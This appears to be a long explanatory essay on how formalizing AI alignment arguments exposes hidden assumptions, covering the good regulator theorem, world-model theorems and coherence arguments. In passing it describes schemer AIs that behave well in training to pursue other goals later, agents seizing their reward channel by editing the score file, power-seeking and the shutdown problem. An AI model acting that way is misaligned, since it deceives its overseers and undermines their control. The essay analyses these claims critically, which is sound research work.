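# How Formalizing AI Alignment Arguments Exposes Their Hidden Assumptions

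## What formalizing an alignment argument involves

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of the case for worrying about alignment began as informal arguments, in essays and forum posts, about how future systems would behave. Researchers have since formalized many of these arguments so that others can check them. Formalizing an argument means restating it either as definitions and a theorem or as a measurable prediction and an experiment to test it. This often reveals a hidden assumption, which is a premise the argument needs but nobody had written down.

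### Six informal claims

The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that controls a system well, from a thermostat to an AI running a factory, must contain a model of what it controls. The title of their 1970 paper, as quoted in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), is "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

According to the coherence argument, capable agents maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average of some numerical score. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each trade around the circle and end up poorer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives this as a reason why competition may select for agents that behave as if they were maximizing expected utility.

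A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. One argument for expecting schemers is that most goals consistent with training lead to scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) states the worry in two steps. First, performing well in training may be a good way to gain power. Second, if it is, a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming, while the other goals compatible with good performance are much more specific. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models sophisticated enough to do it, which is considerably more cautious than concluding that we should expect a schemer.

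The instrumental convergence thesis holds that power is useful for most goals, so agents with very different aims should all want it. Money and influence, for example, help with almost any project. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) traces a leading statement of the thesis to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012.

The informal claim is that training produces learned optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A planning program does this kind of search, but a bottle cap holds water in without searching for anything. The paper says training might produce optimizers with objectives nobody chose. The informal claim is stronger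 because it makes this the expected result.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its actions with a numerical reward. According to one claim about such agents, a capable enough one will seize its reward channel, meaning whatever produces the score, because that earns more reward than doing the task. For example, it might edit the file that records the score.

### Hidden lemmas

People who argue about AI leave many premises unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of them. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual premises and forecasts, but left implicit 32% of their causal premises, 40% of their definitions and 43% of their value judgements. One guest, the computer scientist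 Roman Yampolskiy, likened guaranteeing AI safety to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The comparison works only with the further premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, which Yampolskiy did not state. The percentages are rough, because the language models inferred the missing premises on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent, and because people speak less carefully on a podcast than they write in an essay.

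In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) studies how mathematicians find such premises. He imagines a class discussing Leonhard Euler's formula that, for any polyhedron, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof in which you cut out one face, stretch the remaining surface flat, divide it into triangles, and remove them one by one. The total stays at 1 until a single triangle remains. Then a pupil proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside, for which the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

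One student wants to scrap the formula. Another insists that the hollow cube was never a polyhedron. The teacher calls this move monster-barring, because it narrows the formula's meaning without changing its wording. The teacher prefers to use the proof to split the formula into smaller claims, or lemmas, at least one of which must be false if the formula is. Here the false lemma is the stretching step, because nobody can flatten the hollow cube after cutting out a face.

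Sometimes a counterexample refutes an argument's conclusion without contradicting any of its stated steps. The argument must then rely on an unstated premise, a hidden lemma. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, retells Lakatos's example from analysis. Augustin-Louis Cauchy announced a proof that if a sequence of continuous functions (roughly, curves without jumps) converges, its limit is also continuous. The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, are a counterexample. Their values shrink towards 0 at every x below 1 but stay at 1 when x = 1, so the limit jumps.

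Niels Henrik Abel, who had noted a different counterexample, recommended stating such theorems only for functions that can be written as power series, which excluded many cases in which Cauchy's conclusion holds. Philipp Seidel went back to Cauchy's proof and found the missing condition, uniform convergence. It requires that, from some point in the sequence onwards, every function lies close to the limit over the whole interval. The powers of x don't meet this condition. The first power below 0.01 is the 7th at x = 0.5 and the 459th at x = 0.99, and the power needed grows without bound as x approaches 1. The theorem is true once Seidel's condition is added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) makes the general point that a thesis rather like the refuted one often survives the refutation.

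After stating the missing condition in an alignment argument, anyone who wants to know what AI systems will do also has to find out whether those systems meet it. Mathematicians didn't have to take this second step with Cauchy's theorem, because they could correct it just by adding the missing condition.

### The basic terms, with one example

An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to its situation. Suppose a delivery robot in a hall can go left into a kitchen or right into a corridor that leads to an office and a laboratory. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot breaks down and the run ends. Its designers award 5 points for reaching the kitchen, 2 for the office, 10 for the laboratory and none for anything else.

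This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states (here the places, plus "broken down"), the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The policy "go left" earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points on average. "Go right, then to the laboratory" earns 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and tossing a fair coin in the hall to choose between those two routes earns 6.3. No policy averages more than 8.1, so the laboratory route is the optimal policy.

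A utility function also assigns numbers to outcomes, but it describes the agent rather than the task, as the reward function does. The agent can be described as maximizing the expected value of its utility function. An observer who sees the robot always head for the laboratory could assign it utilities of 10, 5 and 2 for the three rooms, or just as well 1 for the laboratory and 0 for the others. Neither choice has to match the designers' rewards. Levine warns that an agent trained to maximize a reward function often does not adopt it as its effective utility function, especially when deployment differs from training.

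Designers usually train a policy rather than write it by hand, using a learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise its score. The score may not determine which policy training produces. Suppose that throughout training the laboratory had the only red door. "Go to the laboratory" and "go to the red door" then both earn 8.1. If someone later repaints the doors so that only the kitchen's is red, a robot that learned the colour turns left and earns 4.5. (Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a maze in which all the doors happen to be red.) Which rule the robot learns depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The two rules need not be equally likely. If colours are easier to learn than locations, nine training runs in ten might end with the red-door rule.

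Claims about "most goals" also require a probability distribution over goals, which gives each possible reward function a weight so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose exactly one of the three rooms gives 10 points and the other two give none. If each room is equally likely to give the points, the optimal policy turns right with probability 2/3. If the kitchen has 80% of the weight, that probability is 20%, even though the building is the same.

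### What definitions, theorems and experiments contribute

An argument can use "misalignment" in different senses in different premises, and readers will probably miss the change until somebody defines the word. Thorstad finds a common idea in several definitions, that a system's goals or behaviour are unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. A system that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would qualify. It is easy to believe that companies will deploy systems that are misaligned in this sense, but very little follows about catastrophe. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, reserve the word for a system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If an AI burns out a power line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, they call that a mistake.

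Definitions can also split one claim into several. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replaces instrumental convergence with three notions of different strength, so evidence for a weak version is no longer mistaken for evidence for a strong one.

A theorem shows what follows from stated hypotheses. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes, under several strong assumptions, that an agent which minimizes the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its environment must have a deterministic (non-random) policy. This is quite different from the claim in their paper's title, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A proof can be correct and still concern the wrong statement. Levine describes an AI tool that produces a valid formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician wanted,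 and classes this as a gap in the definition of what the tool should do. Checking the proof by computer would not reveal the problem.

A mathematical argument can still leave some of its premises unstated. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines informal and formal presentations of the shutdown problem, which is the difficulty of building AI that people can reliably switch off. It concludes that both kinds of presentation need substantial additional assumptions to support fears of an existential catastrophe.

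An experiment shows whether a real system meets the hypotheses. In one that Thorstad discusses, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This is good evidence that a learned goal can differ from the intended one. Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of failure a catastrophe would require. Both points seem right, so what an experiment contributes to the argument depends heavily on which hypothesis it was designed to test.

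### Strengthened, weakened or relocated

Formalizing an argument can strengthen its claim, weaken it, or make it depend on different premises. To tell which has happened, one can list the premises before and after formalization and check which ones the claim now depends on.

Before it is formalized, the claim that most goals send the robot into the corridor lists only two assumptions, that there are three rooms and that two of them are beyond the corridor. Formalizing it adds two more, that the three rooms have equal weights and that the trained robot follows the optimal policy for its goal. Nobody doubted the floor plan, so the verdict depends on the two additions. If delivery records show that the three destinations come up equally often, and tests show that trained robots take the best route, the verdict is "strengthened". If the records put 80% of the weight on the kitchen, the verdict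 is "weakened". If nobody has any idea of the weights, the verdict is "relocated", because the claim now depends on a different premise that is still undecided.

Shah and colleagues make the first list easy to draw up by publishing their background assumptions and what they infer from each. One assumption is approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps while inputs such as computing power grow gradually. From this they infer that developers can test safety methods step by step as systems improve. A reader who doubts continuity can see immediately that this part of the plan depends on it.

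More often the reader has to list the premises. Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence: that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them. The second may not follow from the first. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. A forecast of catastrophe needs the further premise that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Hardly anyone disputes that power is useful, so the argument depends on what the agents would sacrifice for it. Based on the list of premises alone, the verdict is "relocated". Thorstad also argues that neither the leading informal arguments nor the theorems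 supply what is missing, which would make the verdict "weakened".

Formalizing an alignment argument starts with reading the theorem it cites, because the good regulator claim and the coherence argument both draw their authority from published theorems. The next step is to decide what to count, because the meaning of "most" is a problem in the claims about scheming and power. Terms also need definitions, and the claim about learned optimizers depends on defining them precisely enough to test for one in a trained network. The formal model then has to be compared with reality, since training may not produce the optimal policy of an MDP, and whether an agent tampers with its reward depends partly on how engineers design the agent. Finally, somebody other than the author should go through the finished argument with a checklist.

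## What the good regulator theorem proves about world models

A theorem's title may overstate its result, so anyone checking an argument that cites the theorem should read its hypotheses and conclusion. The coherence debate has this problem too, but it is easiest to see in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), people often take the theorem to mean that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. Applied to AI, this becomes the claim that capable agents must contain world models.

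A world model is roughly a representation that can be used to predict how an agent's environment behaves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses of the term ranging from learned simulators to video generators. The claim that agents contain world models matters for safety because several proposals for verifying an AI's plans need an accurate predictive model of its surroundings. People may be unable to build such models for complex environments, but *General agents contain world models* raises the possibility of extracting them from the agents.

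### Conant and Ashby's proof

Conant and Ashby describe regulation with three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which depends only on S and R. At an airport, S would include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, and R would be what happens in the control tower.

Conant and Ashby first call a regulator good if it always produces an outcome from some desired set, as when a hunter's shot hits the pheasant. For the theorem, they use the entropy of Z instead. If outcome z has probability p(z), the entropy is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). This is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator of the same system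 gives a lower entropy.

A thermostat in a place where half the days are cold and half are hot can either heat or cool. Heating on a cold day or cooling on a hot day makes the room mild, heating on a hot day makes it sweltering, and cooling on a cold day makes it freezing. Suppose the thermostat always cools on hot days, but on cold days it heats with probability q and cools otherwise. The room is then mild with probability 0.5 + 0.5q and freezing the rest of the time. The entropy of the room's temperature is 1 bit at q = 0, 0.81 bits at q = 0.5 and 0 at q = 1.

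The entropy in the middle, 0.81, is higher than 0.5, the average of the entropies at the two ends. This is because entropy is concave, which means that a mixture of two different probability distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies. A graph of the entropy against q therefore bulges upwards, so its lowest point is at one end.

Conant and Ashby's main lemma applies this to any regulator. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives different responses in the same state, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards the response whose outcome is already more common overall (or towards either, if they are equally common) makes the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal. This lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state, which makes the outcome Z a function of the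 state S.

This still allows some randomness in R. If two responses to the same state have the same outcome, the regulator can choose between them at random without raising the entropy. Conant and Ashby exclude this by considering only the simplest optimal regulators, which always give the same response to the same state. R is then a function of S, which is the theorem's conclusion. They call such a regulator a model because applying a mapping to the system's states gives the regulator's responses.

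When a thermostat can only heat or cool, the word "model" seems reasonable. The only policy with zero entropy is to heat when it is cold and cool when it is hot, so anyone watching the thermostat can tell whether the weather is hot or cold.

### Constant responses and freezing rooms

Now suppose the thermostat can also draw air from a cellar that stays mild all year, or run a chiller powerful enough to freeze the room in any weather.

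| Action | Room on a cold day | Room on a hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | mild | sweltering |
| Cool | freezing | mild |
| Cellar air | mild | mild |
| Chiller | freezing | freezing |

A thermostat that draws cellar air every day has zero entropy. Its response is a function of the weather, since a function may give the same value for every input. The thermostat therefore counts as a model of the weather, even though it needs no sensor and watching it would reveal nothing about the weather. The simplicity requirement doesn't exclude this thermostat, because it only rules out random choices. In the everyday sense, drawing cellar air every day is simpler than tracking the weather.

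A thermostat that runs the chiller every day and always freezes the room also produces outcomes with zero entropy, so it counts as a good regulator. It even scores better than one that makes the room mild nine days out of ten and freezing on the tenth, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Entropy is relevant because reaching a goal usually involves narrowing the range of outcomes, but it doesn't take into account which outcome anyone wants.

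The proof also assumes that the regulator has complete information. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator by the probability of each response given S, so S itself is the regulator's input. A thermostat that receives the weather as an input doesn't have to infer it. For such a thermostat, "R is a function of S" means only that its response to any given weather isn't random.

Conant and Ashby acknowledged some of this. They wrote that optimal regulators which are not models can exist but are all unnecessarily complex, which contradicts the "every" in their title. They also reviewed many definitions of a model and granted that an author might seem able to assert almost anything and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions", though they thought their own definition identified a case worth stating. But they made much stronger claims in their abstract, where they called the regulator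 "isomorphic" with the system, which would normally require a one-to-one match, and at the end of the paper, where they concluded that the brain must model its environment. Neither claim follows in any interesting sense if a constant response can be a model.

### Wentworth's and Harwood's repairs

The researcher John Wentworth published two repaired versions in 2021. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later post by Alfred Harwood, summarizes one of them. In this version, the regulator receives an observation X, which may reveal only part of S, and it maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. The expected utility of each action depends on the observation only through the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each state given that observation. Suppose frost on the window and a warning on the radio each make cold weather 80% likely. Any given action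 then has the same expected utility after either observation, so a regulator gains nothing by treating them differently. The simplest optimal regulator responds the same way to both, and its response is a function of the posterior distribution.

This version covers regulators with incomplete information. It also excludes the thermostat that always freezes the room, provided people prefer a mild room. It still allows the thermostat that always uses cellar air, because a constant is also a function of the posterior distribution.

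Wentworth was unsure whether the same result held for entropy. Unlike a regulator that maximizes expected utility, one that minimizes entropy can't deal with each observation separately. If the room is always mild after one observation and always freezing after another, the entropy is zero in each case but 1 bit overall when the two observations are equally common. Harwood proves that the result holds anyway. If a regulator randomizes between two actions after some observation, the overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions it would get by always choosing one action or the other there. Because entropy is concave, at least one of these fixed choices gives a lower entropy, unless the two distributions are identical. Similar reasoning applies when two observations have the same posterior distribution.

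The generalization also lets chance affect the outcome and drops Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that every optimal regulator produces the same distribution of outcomes. But Harwood stresses that all these results are about behaviour, not internal structure. A regulator that calculates the posterior distribution and one that looks up its response in a table can behave identically, and the theorem applies to both.

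Wentworth's other version, called the Gooder Regulator theorem, does concern what is inside the regulator. The regulator receives X, stores some information M about it, and then receives a second input Y that determines its task. It must act using only M and Y. Suppose a garden computer reads a forecast at noon that puts the chance of frost at 10%, 30% or 80%, and keeps a note for the evening. If its only possible task is to protect plants that need covering when the chance of frost is above 50%, the note can be the same for 10% and 30%. If its task could be to protect either those plants or more delicate ones that need covering above 20%, it needs a different note for each forecast.

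The theorem assumes that for any two different posterior distributions, at least one task in the set calls for different actions. An optimal regulator therefore can't store the same M for both. If M also contains no more information than the tasks require, it must be the same whenever the posterior distributions are the same. M then corresponds one to one with the posterior distributions, so it is a model in a much stronger sense than Conant and Ashby's.

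For a neural network, X could be the training data, M the trained weights and Y the inputs that arrive later. The argument that M must distinguish different posterior distributions assumes optimal performance on a rich set of tasks, and real networks may fall well short of that. It doesn't require training to store as little information as possible, which nothing guarantees. Even when the conditions hold, M only has to encode the distribution in some form. The theorem doesn't show whether any part of M corresponds to a particular object or cause in the world.

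### Agents that cope with interventions

Richens and Everitt require much more of a good agent. It must keep making good decisions when somebody changes how its environment works. Levine gives the example of a thermostat that someone has rewired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, it turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. To keep succeeding after changes like this, an agent would have to respond to what causes what.

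The theorem uses a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows how a decision and the variables around it affect the agent's utility. An intervention sets or alters a variable from outside, as when someone makes smoke with a machine instead of waiting for a fire. The agent knows which intervention is in force. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best available policy. If its regret is zero for all mixtures of interventions that alter each variable without reference to the others, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility. If its regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem holds for almost all environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting the best decision.

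The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a garden robot decides each evening whether to cover the plants, and covering them is worthwhile exactly when frost is at least 50% likely. An experimenter who can control the weather wants to find p, the chance of frost under a clear sky. The experimenter clears the sky, forces a frost with probability α, otherwise leaves the frost to chance, and tells the robot all this. The total chance of frost is α + (1 − α)p. If the robot starts covering the plants when α reaches 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2. If under a cloudy sky it starts at α = 0.444, the chance there is 0.1. The experimenter has learned from the robot's decisions alone that clearing the sky doubles the chance of frost.

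Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. The agent contains a model only in the sense that anyone who knows its policy can use it to answer the same questions they could answer with the causal model. As Levine points out, the theorem doesn't show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does so at all.

Richens and Everitt's result requires strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and its decision must not affect its utility by changing the environment. The garden robot meets the second condition because covering plants doesn't change the weather, but most Markov decision processes don't, because actions in them change the state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective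 on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on this, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

They also prove a converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for finding policies with low regret under these interventions. Having the model and being able to act this robustly therefore require the same information. This makes the theorem informative, but it also gives anyone who doubts that an AI system has learned a full causal model equal reason to doubt that the system is this robust.

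### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models*, a later paper by Richens and Everitt with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, considers agents that face many goals in one unchanging environment, which is an MDP without rewards. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

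The theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other. The delivery robot from the previous section doesn't meet this condition, because once it breaks down it can't move again. Suppose instead that a failed move leaves the robot in the hall and that it can always return there from the other rooms. Its attempts to enter the kitchen still succeed with probability 0.9, but an observer doesn't know this probability.

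The observer gives the robot an either-or goal for its next 10 attempts. The robot can aim for at most r successes or for more than r, and its first action shows which it has chosen. When r is 8, "more than 8" has a 74% chance, so an optimal robot chooses it. When r is 9, "at most 9" has a 65% chance, so the robot switches to that. From this switch, the observer can infer that the median number of successes is 9, and hence that the success rate is between about 0.84 and 0.93. With 100 attempts, the range is about 0.01 wide. By asking similar questions about every action in every state, the observer can recover all the transition probabilities.

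For an imperfect agent, the switch reveals less. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.045. An agent with δ = 0.9 fails far more often, but if it maintains that δ for goals of depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.042. So agents that can pursue very long goals must have accurate information about their environment even if they usually fail.

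The theorem's error bound is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, then with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 the bound is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. An agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions and still have learned nothing useful about a rare accident, which may be what a safety researcher wants to know about.

The paper also proves that an agent needs no model when its goals concern only the next step. No procedure can recover even rough transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for such goals. The main theorem therefore depends on the agent having longer-term goals.

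The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. This suggests good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, at least in small environments.

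The theorem assumes that the agent observes its environment fully and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that randomizes must still favour the better of two options when the gap between them is large, so an observer can find roughly where its preference changes. For these agents, δ must be below 1/2, and the estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to handle simpler goals, which makes the hypothesis easier to meet.

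In all these results, the model is something an observer can extract from the agent's behaviour. An agent that was just an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. An observer could calculate the transition probabilities from the table, although no entry in it would be a transition probability. The 2025 paper states explicitly that it proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

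The extracted model also describes the actual environment, which may differ from the agent's own model of it. To recover the agent's own model, we can assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to some model, rather than that it performs well in the real environment. The same procedure then returns that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that agents need one.

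### Controllers that seem to have no model

Simple controllers often work very well, and some seem to do so without a model. If they do, the claim that "every good regulator has a model" looks false. A reader of Harwood's post objects that a room thermostat keeps the temperature where the user sets it without modelling or learning anything. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model.

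Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci reply to this objection in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They return to the idea that regulation means staying within a set of good states that an observer chooses. A thermostat that freezes the room therefore fails if the observer wants it warm. An agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set of joint states of agent and environment, all of them good, that the two never leave once they are in it. The agent doesn't need to observe everything, but the theorem assumes that agent and environment change in discrete steps and without randomness.

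Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 and off at 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. The temperature at the start of each step is therefore 19 or 20 while the heater is on, and 20 or 21 while it is off, so an observer can interpret each heater state as a belief that the temperature is in the corresponding range. These beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive, although the updates may discard details the thermostat doesn't need. Virgo and coauthors prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update in this way and imply that its goal is being met.

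On this definition, even a doorstop has a model. It has only one state, so the observer must always attribute to it the same belief, that the door is in one of the positions that count as good. The authors accept this and call the model trivial. By contrast, a detective's beliefs change with each clue, and most controllers fall in between. The authors offer no method for separating the trivial parts of a model from the rest. They also emphasize that the model belongs partly to the observer, who could interpret the same system differently. So the theorem gives no reason to expect that inspecting the agent's internals would reveal a model.

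This reply keeps the sentence "every good regulator has a model" true by making "model" mean very little. The theorems about robust and general agents suggest a better answer for AI, which is that simple controllers are not counterexamples because they handle only one goal or a narrow range of conditions. The rewired thermostat fails immediately, and an ordinary thermostat can't be given a long sequence of different sub-goals. A system that could handle such things would need much more information about its environment.

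Finding a model inside such a system requires a different kind of evidence. Richens and Everitt discuss work by Li and colleagues (2022) on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues found a representation of the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is much better evidence of an internal model than good predictions alone, because it shows that the network uses the representation. But the evidence mainly concerns the state of the board, not how the environment changes over time. *General agents contain world models* also warns that when researchers train a separate tool to read a network's activations, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, the tool or both.

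An argument that capable AI must contain a world model is therefore weakened if it relies on Conant and Ashby, because their theorem allows a regulator that always gives the same response. The argument is strengthened if "capable" means competent across many long goals or interventions and "contain" means that an observer could recover the model from behaviour. If "contain" means that researchers will find a model represented inside the network, the verdict is "relocated", because the argument then depends on how trained networks store and use what they have learned.

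## Whether coherence theorems show that capable agents maximize expected utility

People who make the coherence argument often cite "coherence theorems" without saying which ones they mean, whereas the good regulator argument relies on a single theorem that anyone can look up. One way to check an argument like the coherence argument is to number its premises and look for a theorem that supports each one.

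Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, states informally that if we can't view an agent's behaviour as fitting one consistent ordering of preferences, the agent "must be executing dominated strategies". A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, an agent that pays to trade in a circle ends up with what it started with, minus the money it paid, so refusing every trade dominates this strategy.

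The whole argument then goes as follows:

1. There are theorems which show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximizing expected utility.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the next thing to do is find the theorems.

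### What the cited theorems prove

The best-known candidate is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Write X ≿ Y if the agent likes lottery X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
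- Independence: if X ≻ Y, the agent still prefers X after someone mixes both lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, the agent prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≿ Y exactly when Σ p(o)u(o), summed over the outcomes o, is at least as high for X as for Y. Dominated strategies don't appear in this theorem, so violating an axiom implies only that no utility function represents the agent's preferences in this way, not that the agent will lose anything. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, which derive both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

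Dutch book theorems do concern losses. Suppose an agent thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that no rain is also 60% likely. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. It then spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. But these theorems restrict only the agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closest to premise 1. In its simplest version, with finitely many states of the world and actions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability. Suppose a town must prepare for a summer that may be dry or wet. Wells are worth 10 in a dry summer and 0 in a wet one, drains are worth 0 and 10, and doing nothing is worth 3 either way. Tossing a coin to choose between wells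 and drains is worth 5 on average in both kinds of summer, so it dominates doing nothing. No probability of a dry summer makes doing nothing maximize expected utility, because either wells or drains always have an expected utility of at least 5.

The numbers 10, 3 and 0 put every outcome on a single scale, which is possible only if the agent's preferences between outcomes are already complete and transitive. So nobody can use this theorem to show that advanced agents will have complete preferences.

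### Preferential gaps

An agent with no preference between X and Y may be indifferent between them, or it may not rank them at all. Completeness rules out the second case. This can seem too obvious to need an argument, because an agent that has to choose between X and Y must choose something. A sweetening test distinguishes the two cases.

Suppose an AI plans a town's public buildings. It has no preference between building a library on Elm Street and building an identical one on Oak Street. Adding one computer to the Oak Street plan makes the AI prefer that plan, so it was indifferent between the two before. The AI also has no preference between a library and a swimming pool, but adding a computer to the library doesn't change that. This is a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

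No single utility function can represent these preferences. Call the library A, the pool B, and a library with one computer fewer A−. The AI prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, A and A− would both equal B in utility and therefore equal each other, which contradicts the AI's preference for A. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau removes completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and finds that the agent is then represented by a set of expected utilities rather than a single one.

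Defenders of completeness use a money pump to argue that gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it worse off. The town plans to build the library, and the AI knows in advance which two offers a contractor will make.

At node 1, the AI can keep A or swap it for B. Only if it swaps does it reach node 2, where it can keep B or swap it for A−. It has no preference between the options at either node, so it may swap at both. If it does, the town gets a library with a computer missing when it could have had the full library.

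The AI's preferences allow this loss but don't force it, since they also allow it to refuse either offer. It can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. At node 2 it has already turned down A, and it likes A− less than A, so it keeps the pool. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

This also works for longer series of offers if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy made the agent take C even though it preferred B, because B is worse than some A it turned down earlier. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both B and C were worse than A, so it wouldn't have given up A to reach them.

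If an agent accepts every swap between goods it has no preference between, an exploiter can choose the direction of each swap to complete a losing cycle. But the agent's preferences don't require it to accept these swaps, and if it remembers what it has turned down, it can refuse the one that would complete the cycle.

### Gustafsson's money pumps

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes a much stronger case in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He requires that the agent know all the offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you needn't be irrational.

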